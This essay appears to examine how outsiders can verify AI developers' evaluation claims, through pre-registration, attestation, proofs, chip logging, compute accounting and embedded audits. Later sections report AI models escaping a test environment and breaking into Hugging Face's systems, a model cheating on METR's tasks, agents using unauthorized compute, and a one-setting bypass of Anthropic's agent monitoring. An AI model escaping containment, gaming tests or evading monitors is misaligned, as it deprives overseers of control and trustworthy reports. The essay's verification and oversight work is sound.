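Knowledge of later events can refute a claimed cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Talkie, a model with an intended cutoff of 1930, correctly named the US president of 1936. One right answer could be luck, since Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930. A test of 100 unpredictable questions with four options each leaves less room for doubt, because a model without the relevant knowledge gets about 25 right, and gets 40 or more right less than once in a thousand attempts.

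If the invented developer's model correctly answered 40 questions about events in May, some of its training data would have to be from May or later. The developer could reply that it had frozen only the pretraining data on 1 March. The developer therefore has to specify which data its claim covers before a test can refute it.

A score at chance level proves much less. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model on 12,262 Chinese books selected as written before 1840, then searched the collection for later material that the cleaning had missed. At least four of the books, making up 0.05% of the text, seemed to be from after 1840, and one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

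Liu's main test measured the model's error in predicting court histories for each year, relative to a modern model's. This relative error was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. It rose slowly from the 1770s and faster in the 1820s. The court chronicles that dominate the most recent part of the collection end in 1820. The test therefore showed which sources the model had learned from, not the date of the newest book.

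In an experiment with smaller models, Liu added later court records and other books, which increased the training text by 2.7%. The rise in relative error after 1840 shrank from 33% to 16%, so the test could detect an addition of that size. But none of the tests on the model revealed the leftover books and notes, which Liu found only by searching the training text.

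## Checkpoint selection and evaluation runs

Even a model trained on clean data can get a misleading score if the developer chose the checkpoint because of that score. Suppose a training run leaves 20 candidate checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 70%. The developer gives all of them a test of 500 questions. The standard error of one score, the typical size of its random error, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

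or about 2 percentage points. If the 20 errors are independent, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors above the truth, which is about 3.8 points. The developer can therefore expect to report almost 74% for a model that deserves 70%, without a single false number in its report. With 100 candidates, the expected excess is about 5.1 points.

The real excess is smaller because all the checkpoints answer the same questions. If the 500 questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, and no checkpoint gains an advantage. Only questions that some checkpoints get right and others get wrong can separate them. If *d* is the share of questions on which two typical checkpoints differ in this way, and *n* is the number of questions, the expected excess for 20 candidates is roughly

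1.87 × √(*d* / 2*n*)

Independent checkpoints with 70% accuracy would differ on 42% of the questions, which gives the excess of 3.8 points. The excess falls to 1.9 points if they differ on 10.5% of the questions, and to 1.2 points if they differ on 4.2%. Readers can calculate this share, *d*, only if the developer publishes its results for each question.

Choosing the checkpoint that scores best is reasonable, since it may really be better than the others, but it is a mistake to report the winning score as an unbiased measure of its performance. A developer can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and testing it on another. The second score is unbiased if the developer chose the checkpoint before seeing any results on the second set.

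A developer might prefer to report the lowest score on a test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic reported the highest score from several snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, so any selection bias made the model look more dangerous.

A developer can also get a misleading result by repeating a test. Suppose a model must score below 67% to count as safe, and its true accuracy is 70%. The model has a 7% chance of passing a single 500-question test. If the developer runs the test 20 times with fresh questions each time, the chance of at least one pass is about 77%.

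### A protocol for the invented timeline

The invented developer can rule out much of this by registering its decisions in a public log before it knows their consequences:

1. On 20 May, it registers its rule for choosing a checkpoint and the hashes of all 20 candidates.
2. On 2 June, it registers the hash of the checkpoint that the rule selected.
3. On 4 June, it registers its evaluation plan. The plan sets out the tests, the number of runs, the scoring program, the treatment of refusals and crashes, the threshold for each test, and what happens if a score crosses it. It also names a future value from a randomness beacon.
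4. At noon on 5 June, the beacon publishes that value. It determines which questions to draw from a pool that an outside party has kept secret, and it seeds the random choices in the model's answers.
5. From 5 to 12 June, the developer logs the start of every run, with a run number and the checkpoint's hash. When the run ends, it logs the result or the reason for stopping.
6. After the release on 1 July, it opens the records to a reviewer, who recomputes the scores, applies the selection rule again and compares the tested hash with the release version.

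| Abuse | What blocks it | What a cheat could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the checkpoint after seeing the scores | The log entry for the choice is older than the beacon value that drew the questions | Choose by the results of a similar private test in May |
| Repeating the test until the model passes | The plan fixes the number of runs, and each run has a start entry | Run tests without logging them |
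| Swapping the model | Every run has a hash to compare with the release version | Log the right hash but test other weights |
| Writing the threshold after the results | The log dates the plan to 4 June | Write a threshold so vague that any result fits |

The start entries matter because a developer that logged only finished runs could stop any run with poor partial scores and leave no record of it. The hash in each entry should cover the full manifest, including filters and the system prompt. Anthropic explains in its September 2026 system card that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so a hash of the weights alone could not show which model a test had used.

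### The GPT-4 predictions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that before training ended, the company registered predictions of GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It had extrapolated from smaller models that used at most a thousandth of the computing power. According to OpenAI, the predictions were accurate except for the easiest group of problems, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected.

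A correct prediction made in advance would be good evidence that a company understands how its models improve. But OpenAI gave outsiders no way to check when it made its predictions or whether it made others. Publishing a hash of the predictions would have shown the latest date they could have been made. Outsiders would also have needed to know the earliest date training could have ended, which OpenAI could have shown by using a fresh beacon value to shuffle the last batches of data.

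### The o1 checkpoints

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024. In its system card, o1 scored worse on several tests than o1-preview, released in September. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by thezvi, quotes the public exchange that followed. When the analyst Dylan Patel asked how OpenAI had made the model worse, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. It had run the tests for its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon was "not entirely sure" why OpenAI had not communicated this better.

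thezvi had written a first draft of the review before learning this. On 11 December the blogger asked OpenAI which parts of the card described the released model, and had received no substantive answer two days later. A later version of the card named both checkpoints. OpenAI had used the near-final one for the Preparedness tests and external red teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the release version for its main safety tests. So the card did contain results for the released model, contrary to what the blog post's title suggests, but the results on catastrophic risk came from other weights.

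The order of events was not in dispute. OpenAI ran its tests before the release, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes a joint test by the US and UK AI safety institutes that also preceded it. A checkpoint hash next to each score would have revealed the problem, but accurate timestamps on every result would not have.

Roon's defence was that the Preparedness tests are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities, and that the released model was better than the scores suggested. But underestimating a model is a problem for a safety test because, as thezvi argued, a developer that wants to rule out a danger needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and tests of a weaker checkpoint give a lower limit.

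OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied because the two checkpoints shared a base model and differed only in small post-training improvements. This is plausible for questions that mainly test knowledge, but less convincing for tests in which a model works on its own with software tools. METR, an organisation that runs such tests, estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed in o1 were probably spurious, for example because the model did not use its tools correctly. A checkpoint that follows instructions better could avoid many of these failures even with the same knowledge.

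### How later reports identify the tested model

OpenAI (2025) was clearer in its system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The company again listed a near-final and a launched checkpoint. It used the near-final one for red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants, and the launched one for everything else. It stated that its risk recommendations remained valid for the launched checkpoint, but did not explain how it reached that conclusion.

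According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint", so readers cannot tell whether any score belongs to the weights that users got. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is better because its results are for the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated. Anthropic's September 2026 card has a nearly identical rule.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) identifies the model version for some tests but does not seem to give a general rule for identifying the version behind the company's own results. It also says that scores for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those in earlier cards. The name "GPT-5.5" can therefore refer to more than one set of weights, and a reader who finds two different scores for it cannot tell whether the model or the test changed.

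Outside testers often get an earlier version than the company tests itself. xAI gave them an early snapshot of Grok 4.20. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, and a variant without the usual guardrails. Anthropic gave its external evaluators different iterations, with or without training against harmful answers. This is practical because outsiders need weeks for their work and a variant without safeguards reveals more about a model's abilities. But the most independent evidence therefore often comes from testing weights that users never get.

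The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers and noted whether each had run its final safety tests on the version it released. It credited Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai with doing so for the models it examined, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute relied largely on the companies' own documents, so its comparison is a check on what they disclose.

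STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, goes further. It calls for developers to report the exact version tested, the number of runs and how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release. It also calls for them to report which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered these conditions in advance. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports concretely specified what would have changed its conclusion. All three were published before the standard, so the developers had not broken a commitment to follow it.

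### Running the test inside attested hardware

A log entry with the right hash does not prove that those weights produced the answers. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address this with an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. The test works as follows:

1. The enclave starts and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that contains the public half of this key and a fingerprint of the software in the enclave.
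2. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the questions and the scoring program, so that only the enclave can read them.
3. The enclave hashes everything it has received, runs the test and outputs one overall result.
4. The hardware signs a second statement that ties the result to the hashes, and the enclave publishes it in a log.

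The enclave hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the auditor. After release, a second enclave can load only weights whose hash matches the audited model's, and attach a signed statement to each answer it gives a user. This would link the evaluated checkpoint to the model that users reach through an API, which a published hash alone cannot do.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They ran 500 prompts on each of three benchmarks:

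| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors and about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the GPU cost appears to compare ordinary processors with a GPU, both without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times with GPUs that support enclaves. However, a large model needs many GPUs working together, and the technology they describe did not yet support that.

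Fitting the model into the enclave's memory required rounding its weights to four bits. The rounded model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the GPU, although the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in. An enclave can do the rounding and sign a statement that the rounded file came from the original. This shows where the tested model came from, but not that it is as capable as the original. A developer could therefore truthfully attest a reassuring score for a weaker version of its model.

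Readers also have to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protections in this kind of hardware. Running the same test on hardware from several makers makes the result harder to forge, but a breach of any one maker's hardware could leak the weights.

On the invented timeline, the attestation would prove that the checkpoint of 2 June produced the reported score. The inputs must still include the beacon value, because otherwise the run could be from May. The developer could run the enclave 20 times and show readers only the most convenient result. Because every signed statement would be genuine, the reviewer needs the log's start entries to count the runs.

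### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof can bind a score to committed weights without special hardware. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) sets out what such a proof has to contain. The public part is the model's architecture, the test texts, a commitment to the released weights, and the claimed score, such as the average error on those texts. The weights and all intermediate results stay secret.

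The main obstacle is computing time. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At that speed, 500 short questions would take up to 125 hours on one GPU, which a company could easily afford for a single important test. If the time grew in proportion to model size, one run of a trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours. Proofs would also take longer for tests in which a model works for hours with software tools, because these involve far more text than a short question. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says these proofs still require too much computation for routine use with models of tens of billions of parameters, and treats them as an option for the medium to long term. This assessment seems right for everyday use, but too pessimistic for a short multiple-choice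 test before a release.

Proving only the scoring takes much less computation. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a tool that computes standard text scores inside a zero-knowledge proof, which lets readers confirm a closed model's score without seeing its answers. However, the proof starts from the answers, so it would be just as valid if another model or a person had written them. *ZKPROV* (2025) addresses the link between a model's answers and an authorised training dataset, and demonstrates its method on a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

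Zero-knowledge proofs of scores share two weaknesses with attestation. A proof doesn't show when it was made, and a developer can produce proofs for 20 checkpoints and publish only the one with the highest score. The developer therefore still needs to register its choice of checkpoint before the test questions are set.

### Questions written after the weights

All of this gives outsiders more reason to trust a score, but a model could still score well because it trained on the questions. The simplest safeguard is to write the questions after the developer has committed to the weights. If the invented developer publishes its checkpoint's hash on 2 June and experts start writing new problems on 3 June, the answers cannot be in the training data, and the developer cannot have picked this checkpoint for its score on those problems. Outsiders can establish both without the data archive, the training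 transcript or a replay.

The reviewer still has to make sure that the answers come from the committed weights, either by using an enclave or by running the model on a computer the reviewer controls. If the weights are public, anyone can download the files, compare the hash and run the test. With a closed model, the questions pass through the company's servers, so the people who wrote them should use them only once.

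Testing a model on questions written after its training ended is stronger than relying on secrecy, because those questions could not have leaked into the training data. OpenAI describes one of its biological tests for GPT-5.6 as uncontaminated because the company created it with a partner and never published it. That is reasonable evidence, but readers have to trust that nobody leaked the questions or accidentally included them in the training data.

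The drawbacks are that experts need time to write good problems and that the new set may be harder or easier than the old one. A small set also makes it harder to rule out chance. Suppose the model scores 80% on a published benchmark of 500 questions and 70% on new ones of equal difficulty. With 100 new questions, the standard error of the gap is about 4.9 points, so a 10-point gap is only just convincing. Using 500 new questions reduces the standard error to 2.7 points, which makes chance a very unlikely explanation.

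### Plans that fit any outcome

A dated evaluation plan is useful only if it settles the important choices, such as how to count refusals. OpenAI uses 80% as the threshold on a biology test of 60 questions. An earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% when they counted as right. A developer that had not fixed this rule in advance could have reported a score on either side of the threshold. A plan should also specify how far from the threshold a score must be to count as above or below it, because the standard error on a test this short is about five points.

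The answer format can matter as much. Reed and colleagues point out that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer, but o3 scored 44% and o1 35% when they had to find every correct answer. A developer that wanted to report no increase in risk would have preferred the first format. There is no sign that OpenAI chose it for that reason, since the test's makers published their recommendation on format later.

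A plan should also explain how the results combine. The GPT-5.6 models exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of four tests for the "High" level of biological risk, and the company treated the models as High. Readers do not know how OpenAI would have classified them if they had exceeded only two. They also cannot tell when OpenAI set the thresholds, because the thresholds and scores appear in the same document.

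Some judgements are hard to write down in advance. According to the LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's evaluations for its higher risk levels have drifted from formal tests to "what are largely vibe checks", because the models keep getting top scores on the formal ones. Unexpected behaviour can also make a sensible plan unworkable. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's software tasks that the score depended heavily on how the cheating was counted. METR therefore did not consider the score robust and relied on other evidence. In such cases, a developer should be free to depart from its plan as long as it logs the change with a reason and publishes the result that the original plan would have given. Reed and colleagues likewise suggest that companies register indicative conditions that they may later revise.

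A good plan also doesn't stop a developer from running private trials and using the results to shape the selection rule. Finding these trials requires evidence from outside the evaluation log, such as records of computer use.

### Changes after the test

Developers often keep improving a model until shortly before release, sometimes in response to test results. In its automated search for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards, OpenAI found an attack that worked 10% of the time. It strengthened the safeguards in response, and the same attack then never worked. Fixing the problem was clearly right, but retesting the attack that prompted the fix doesn't show how well the safeguards block other attacks. The UK AI Security Institute found new general attacks in every round of its own testing and expected further work to find similar ones.

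Requiring a full new round of tests after every change would give developers a reason to leave known problems unfixed, but if no change required one, a developer could test a harmless version and release another. Anthropic's original scaling policy required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute. A few days of post-training would fall far below that threshold but could still change how well a model uses tools.

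As a practical compromise, the invented developer would run a short comparison whenever the manifest's hash changes after 12 June, giving the old and new versions the same automated tests. If the two versions differ on 10.5% of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 1.5 points. The developer could commit to repeating the slower expert tests if any score moves by more than twice that, or 3 points. The automated tests should include tasks with tools, since a test of knowledge alone could easily have missed the improvement in o1. The design in *zkLLMPoT* allows a single proof about two sets of secret weights, which could show the difference in scores to an outsider who may not see either version.

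The right limit depends on the danger and on how close the first scores were to the threshold. The developer should set it in the plan of 4 June, because by the time a late change is ready, the developer will know how many days retesting would add.

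## Runs and records that were left out

A developer can hash, timestamp and log only what it chooses to record. The methods described so far can show that an entry is genuine and when it was made, but none can show that the record is complete, with nothing relevant left out. A developer can prove that a test took place by producing its record, but to prove that no other test took place, it would have to account for every computer that could have run one.

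Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), while calling for slower AI development. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but, he wrote, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

### A valid record with a test missing

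Suppose the invented developer follows the whole protocol for choosing and evaluating its checkpoint. It counts a model as safe if it scores below 67% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. On 25 May, the developer tries a version of the test without logging it, and the model scores 74% when it can search a library of scientific papers and 61% when it can't. On 4 June, the developer registers a plan that leaves out the library. A beacon draws new questions on 5 June, the model scores about 61% again, and the hash of the tested model matches that of the released version. Every entry is genuine and every date is correct, but readers will wrongly conclude that the developer designed the test before it knew how the model would do.

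Unrecorded training runs can mislead readers in a similar way. Suppose the developer's post-training method produces a model that passes its honesty tests in only 30% of runs, depending on random choices during the run. Five private attempts have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of producing at least one pass. If one passes, the developer can repeat it with the same random seed and log the repeat as it happens. A reviewer could replay any part of the logged run without learning that the method usually fails. If the protocol required a fresh beacon value as the seed, the developer couldn't repeat a known success, and the logged run would again have a 30% chance of passing. The private attempts could still help the developer find settings that pass more often.

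Many omissions are innocent. AI companies run thousands of small experiments, programs crash before they write a log entry, and an engineer who tries out a script may not think of it as an evaluation. A developer that claims its log is complete therefore needs to say what the log covers, because nobody can check a claim to have recorded "everything relevant". The developer could claim, for example, that the log contains every test of this run's checkpoints on biological questions, and every training run of more than 1,000 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). A reviewer can then look for counterexamples.

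### Trusted platform modules

One way to limit the developer's control over the record is to have the hardware sign it. Many servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security component that stores keys and hashes. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe AICert, a demonstration by the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security that uses TPMs to certify a training run:

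1. When the server starts, it hashes its firmware and critical system files, and the TPM combines the hashes in its registers.
2. AICert adds the training code and data to this record.
3. After training, it adds the finished weights.
4. The TPM signs the result, which becomes a certificate for the model.

Software can't simply overwrite a TPM register. For each new measurement *m*, the TPM replaces the register's value *R* with

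*R*′ = H(*R* ‖ *m*)

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. A developer that loaded an extra file would have to restart the machine to get back to the value for a clean run.

Unlike replay, this method doesn't require anyone to repeat the training, so rounding differences between chips don't matter. But AICert is an early demonstration that covers only fine-tuning on publicly available data, on servers rented from Microsoft's Azure service. No third party had audited it, and nobody had tested how well it resists attack. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they concede that the project doesn't yet address how to detect poisoned data. The claim about backdoors is therefore too strong, because the certificate only identifies the data, and someone still has to inspect it.

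A certificate also covers only the run that produced it. TPMs have counters that software can raise but not lower, and a developer could use one to number its runs. If the training program raised the counter before each run and put the value in the certificate, a gap between certificates 41 and 43 would show that run 42 was left out. A dishonest developer could avoid the gap by doing the extra run on another machine.

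### Chips that log their weights

Inspectors could catch runs on other machines only if every chip that could do the work kept a log. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips occasionally log a hash of the weights held in their memory. An inspector would later read the logs of randomly chosen chips, and the developer would have to show which recorded run produced each hash. A large model is spread over many chips, so the developer would also have to record how it divided the weights among them.

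Suppose the invented developer has 20,000 chips. Each chip logs a hash at random times, about once a day on average, and an inspector reads the logs of 200 chips. If the developer secretly trains a model on 1,000 chips for three days, the inspector has a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one hash from that run. If it secretly tests a checkpoint on 16 chips for seven hours, the chance is about 4%.

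A hash from a secret test is also easier to explain away, because the developer can truthfully say that it belongs to an already registered checkpoint. The inspector would become suspicious only if the chip's log showed the checkpoint in use on 25 May, when the developer had recorded no work with it. The chip therefore has to log reliable times as well as hashes.

Scher and Thiergart describe a more ambitious design, in which a secure processor next to the AI chip saves snapshots of the chip's memory. A verifier could compare these with the work the developer has declared. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. But they expected most of the hardware mechanisms they reviewed to need years of research.

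### Clocks, keys and physical access

A TPM's clock shows how long the device has been running, and its owner can set it forward, so a signed record doesn't establish a calendar date by itself. The developer still needs a beacon value and an entry in a public log to bound the date.

The signing key is a more serious weakness. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts the key from a chip that reports its own location can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. A developer with the key could likewise sign a log of weights that the chip never held. Researchers have extracted keys from several generations of commercial security hardware, sometimes with software alone and sometimes with access to the machine. Unlike most attackers, an AI company owns the chips and can work on them undisturbed for months. Scher and Thiergart's design therefore includes an enclosure that destroys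 the chip if it detects tampering.

AICert avoids part of this problem because the cloud company supplies a virtual TPM, which is a TPM implemented in software. This works for a developer that rents its servers from Microsoft, as long as readers trust Microsoft. A developer that runs its own data centres would control the virtual TPM used to check its work.

Outsiders also need to know which chips exist. A perfect log of the work done on 20,000 chips does not show what the developer did on 500 older chips or on servers rented under a subsidiary's name. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory onwards, because few companies make them and secret data centres may be hard to find.

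### Accounting for chip-hours

Computing time can also reveal a run that was left out. In compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart describe it, the developer records what its chips did, and a verifier checks the record, for example by rerunning some of the declared work. The developer then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

From 1 March to 1 July, which is 122 days, the invented developer's 20,000 chips provide

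20,000 × 122 × 24 = 58.56 million chip-hours

The recorded training run used 16,000 chips for 80 days, or 30.72 million chip-hours. Suppose other recorded work and known idle time explain most of the rest, and crashes, repairs and imprecise records leave 1% of the total, about 586,000 chip-hours, unexplained.

The table shows how long various secret runs would take. It assumes a model with a trillion parameters and chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that peak in training and 10% when the model answers questions.

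| Secret work | Chip-hours | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one checkpoint on 10,000 questions, at 2,000 tokens each | 110 | 0.0002% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 420 | 0.0007% |
| Testing 20 checkpoints on the same questions | 2,200 | 0.004% |
| Five post-training runs, each on 1,000 chips for five days | 600,000 | 1% |
| Repeating the training from mid-April to 20 May | 13.4 million | 23% |

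Compute accounting is therefore a good defence against a clean second run of the main training, which would leave a huge gap in the register. But it is useless against a secret evaluation, because detecting the 110 chip-hours of a single test would require a register accurate to about one part in 500,000. The unexplained 1% would even be enough to train an 80-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

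The developer can widen the gap by understating its efficiency. If its chips ran at 40% of their best speed in the main run but it claims 38%, the same training appears to need 32.3 million chip-hours. The extra 1.6 million chip-hours could hide all five post-training runs. A reviewer can check the claimed speed by replaying part of the training on the same kind of chips and timing it.

Some companies may not have a register good enough to check. METR assessed several developers and noted that they vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use of computing power. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites this observation in discussing how AI agents could use unauthorized computing power to keep working without anyone's knowledge. Better accounting would help a company find runs that its own managers didn't know about.

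### Assessors inside the company

A secret test involves people even if it uses almost no computing time. Someone has to start it, someone usually asks for the result, and the scores may appear in a chat channel or on a slide. An assessor who works in the office might notice this activity, but an outsider who reads only the evaluation log would not.

Charnock and colleagues define an embedded assessment as one that gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. They recommend that evaluators also attend relevant meetings and read internal messages. In the invented timeline, an evaluator could ask several engineers what they ran in the last week of May, look up the jobs the cluster started that week, and compare both with the log. To hide the 25 May test, the developer would have to remove every record of it that the evaluator could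 see and rely on everyone involved to keep quiet.

METR's first assessment of this kind, in March 2026, shows that insiders can find gaps in a record that Anthropic itself seems to have believed was more complete. One METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic that the software labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the tester could bypass it by changing a single setting to give an agent's traffic another label. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's systems. The tester also found a bug that prevented the monitoring of calls by subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours.

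A second assessment was more constrained. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the models' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. The planned two-day visit took six days because the investigators needed to clarify questions and fill gaps in an earlier version of their report. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Unlike readers of a finished document, they could ask for a more comprehensive set of transcripts, and they did so to address limitations in the first set.

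If a company decides when to invite assessors, it may choose a time when it expects good results. If visits follow a fixed schedule, staff can tidy up beforehand. Reviews triggered by certain events, such as a large increase in a model's abilities, depend on the company to report those events. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, as the United States has in nuclear power plants and its largest banks. This would be particularly valuable for checking claims about the order of steps, since an assessor who was in the building on 25 May wouldn't have to reconstruct that day from records in August.

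Even a permanent assessor can miss things, and one who depends on the company for future work may hesitate to report problems. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the peak of current practice and the second, with more access to confidential information, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception. An auditor today can reasonably report that a search found no missing tests, but should not certify that none exist.

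### What assessors may publish

Outsiders learn what an assessor found only if the assessor is allowed to publish it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

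These terms improve on those of the earlier assessments. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any confidential information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. METR's wider report on several developers, including Anthropic, left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies be allowed to redact sensitive material but not merely unfavourable findings, and that evaluators say whether the redactions affect their conclusions.

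When a claim is about the order of steps, the redacted detail could be the date. If an assessor wrote that the developer had run a biological test on 25 May, and the public version said only "before release", readers could not tell whether the test came before the plan of 4 June. A delay in publishing the report can matter just as much when it is about a model the company is about to release. The assessor can limit both problems by publishing a salted hash of the full report on the day it is finished, so that a court or regulator can later check the report against it.

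The agreed scope also limits what readers can conclude. An assessor who came to test the monitoring of AI agents may never see the evaluation records. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies grant requests for further information unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they explain any refusal to the evaluator. A public list of refused requests, with sensitive details removed, would help readers see what an assessor could not examine.

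### Dates and retention periods in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish a report before or when they deploy a new model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. "Deploy" means making the model available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. The law doesn't set the order of tests and decisions inside the company, so the invented developer could finish its tests on the evening of 30 June and still publish on time.

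Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If a developer redacts a document it has to publish, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years. These requirements don't oblige developers to keep checkpoints, training logs or records of abandoned tests.

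New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have required them to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and to keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Later amendments replaced much of the act with provisions modelled on California's, so the 2025 text is more useful as an example of how to write a record-keeping duty than as a guide to current requirements.

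The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a longer period. Signatories whose models pose the greatest risks must keep documentation of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after they put the model on the market. They must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market. As Charnock and colleagues note, signatories must also ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models.

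Illinois comes closest to requiring a check on completeness. Charnock and colleagues quote a clause in its SB 315 that requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". An annual auditor could ask to see abandoned runs as well as finished ones, but by the time of the audit, employees may be able to describe a test from months earlier only from memory, unless the company had to keep a record of it.

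None of the Californian or European rules requires developers to timestamp their records. A regulator could add this with little extra work, for example by making developers register a hash of each evaluation plan and result on the day they write it. Records kept for the required ten years are more useful if nobody can rewrite them in that time.

### False statements and whistleblowers

Legal penalties give developers a reason not to hide a run that no technical method would find. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a leading AI company. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

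The European penalties are much larger. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. If the Commission asked the invented developer for all its biological tests and the developer left out the 25 May test, the omission could be an offence. Before that request, a company that had claimed only to have logged "our final evaluations" might not have said anything false.

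Someone still has to discover that a run or record was left out. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, and both already exist in other fields, unlike most of the hardware they discuss. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally and monthly updates on their reports.

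An engineer who starts training jobs may fall outside that definition, although California's general employment law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law. Embedded assessors probably aren't covered as employees of the company either. Charnock and colleagues want the assessors' contracts to preserve any whistleblowing rights they have and to protect them from retaliation by the developer or their own organisation.

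Whistleblowers are more useful if the developer has made a precise claim. An employee who remembers a test on 25 May that was left out can't easily show that a vague report was false. But if the developer has signed a statement that the log lists every biological test since 20 May, one dated message with the missing score would refute it.

### The proposed waiting period

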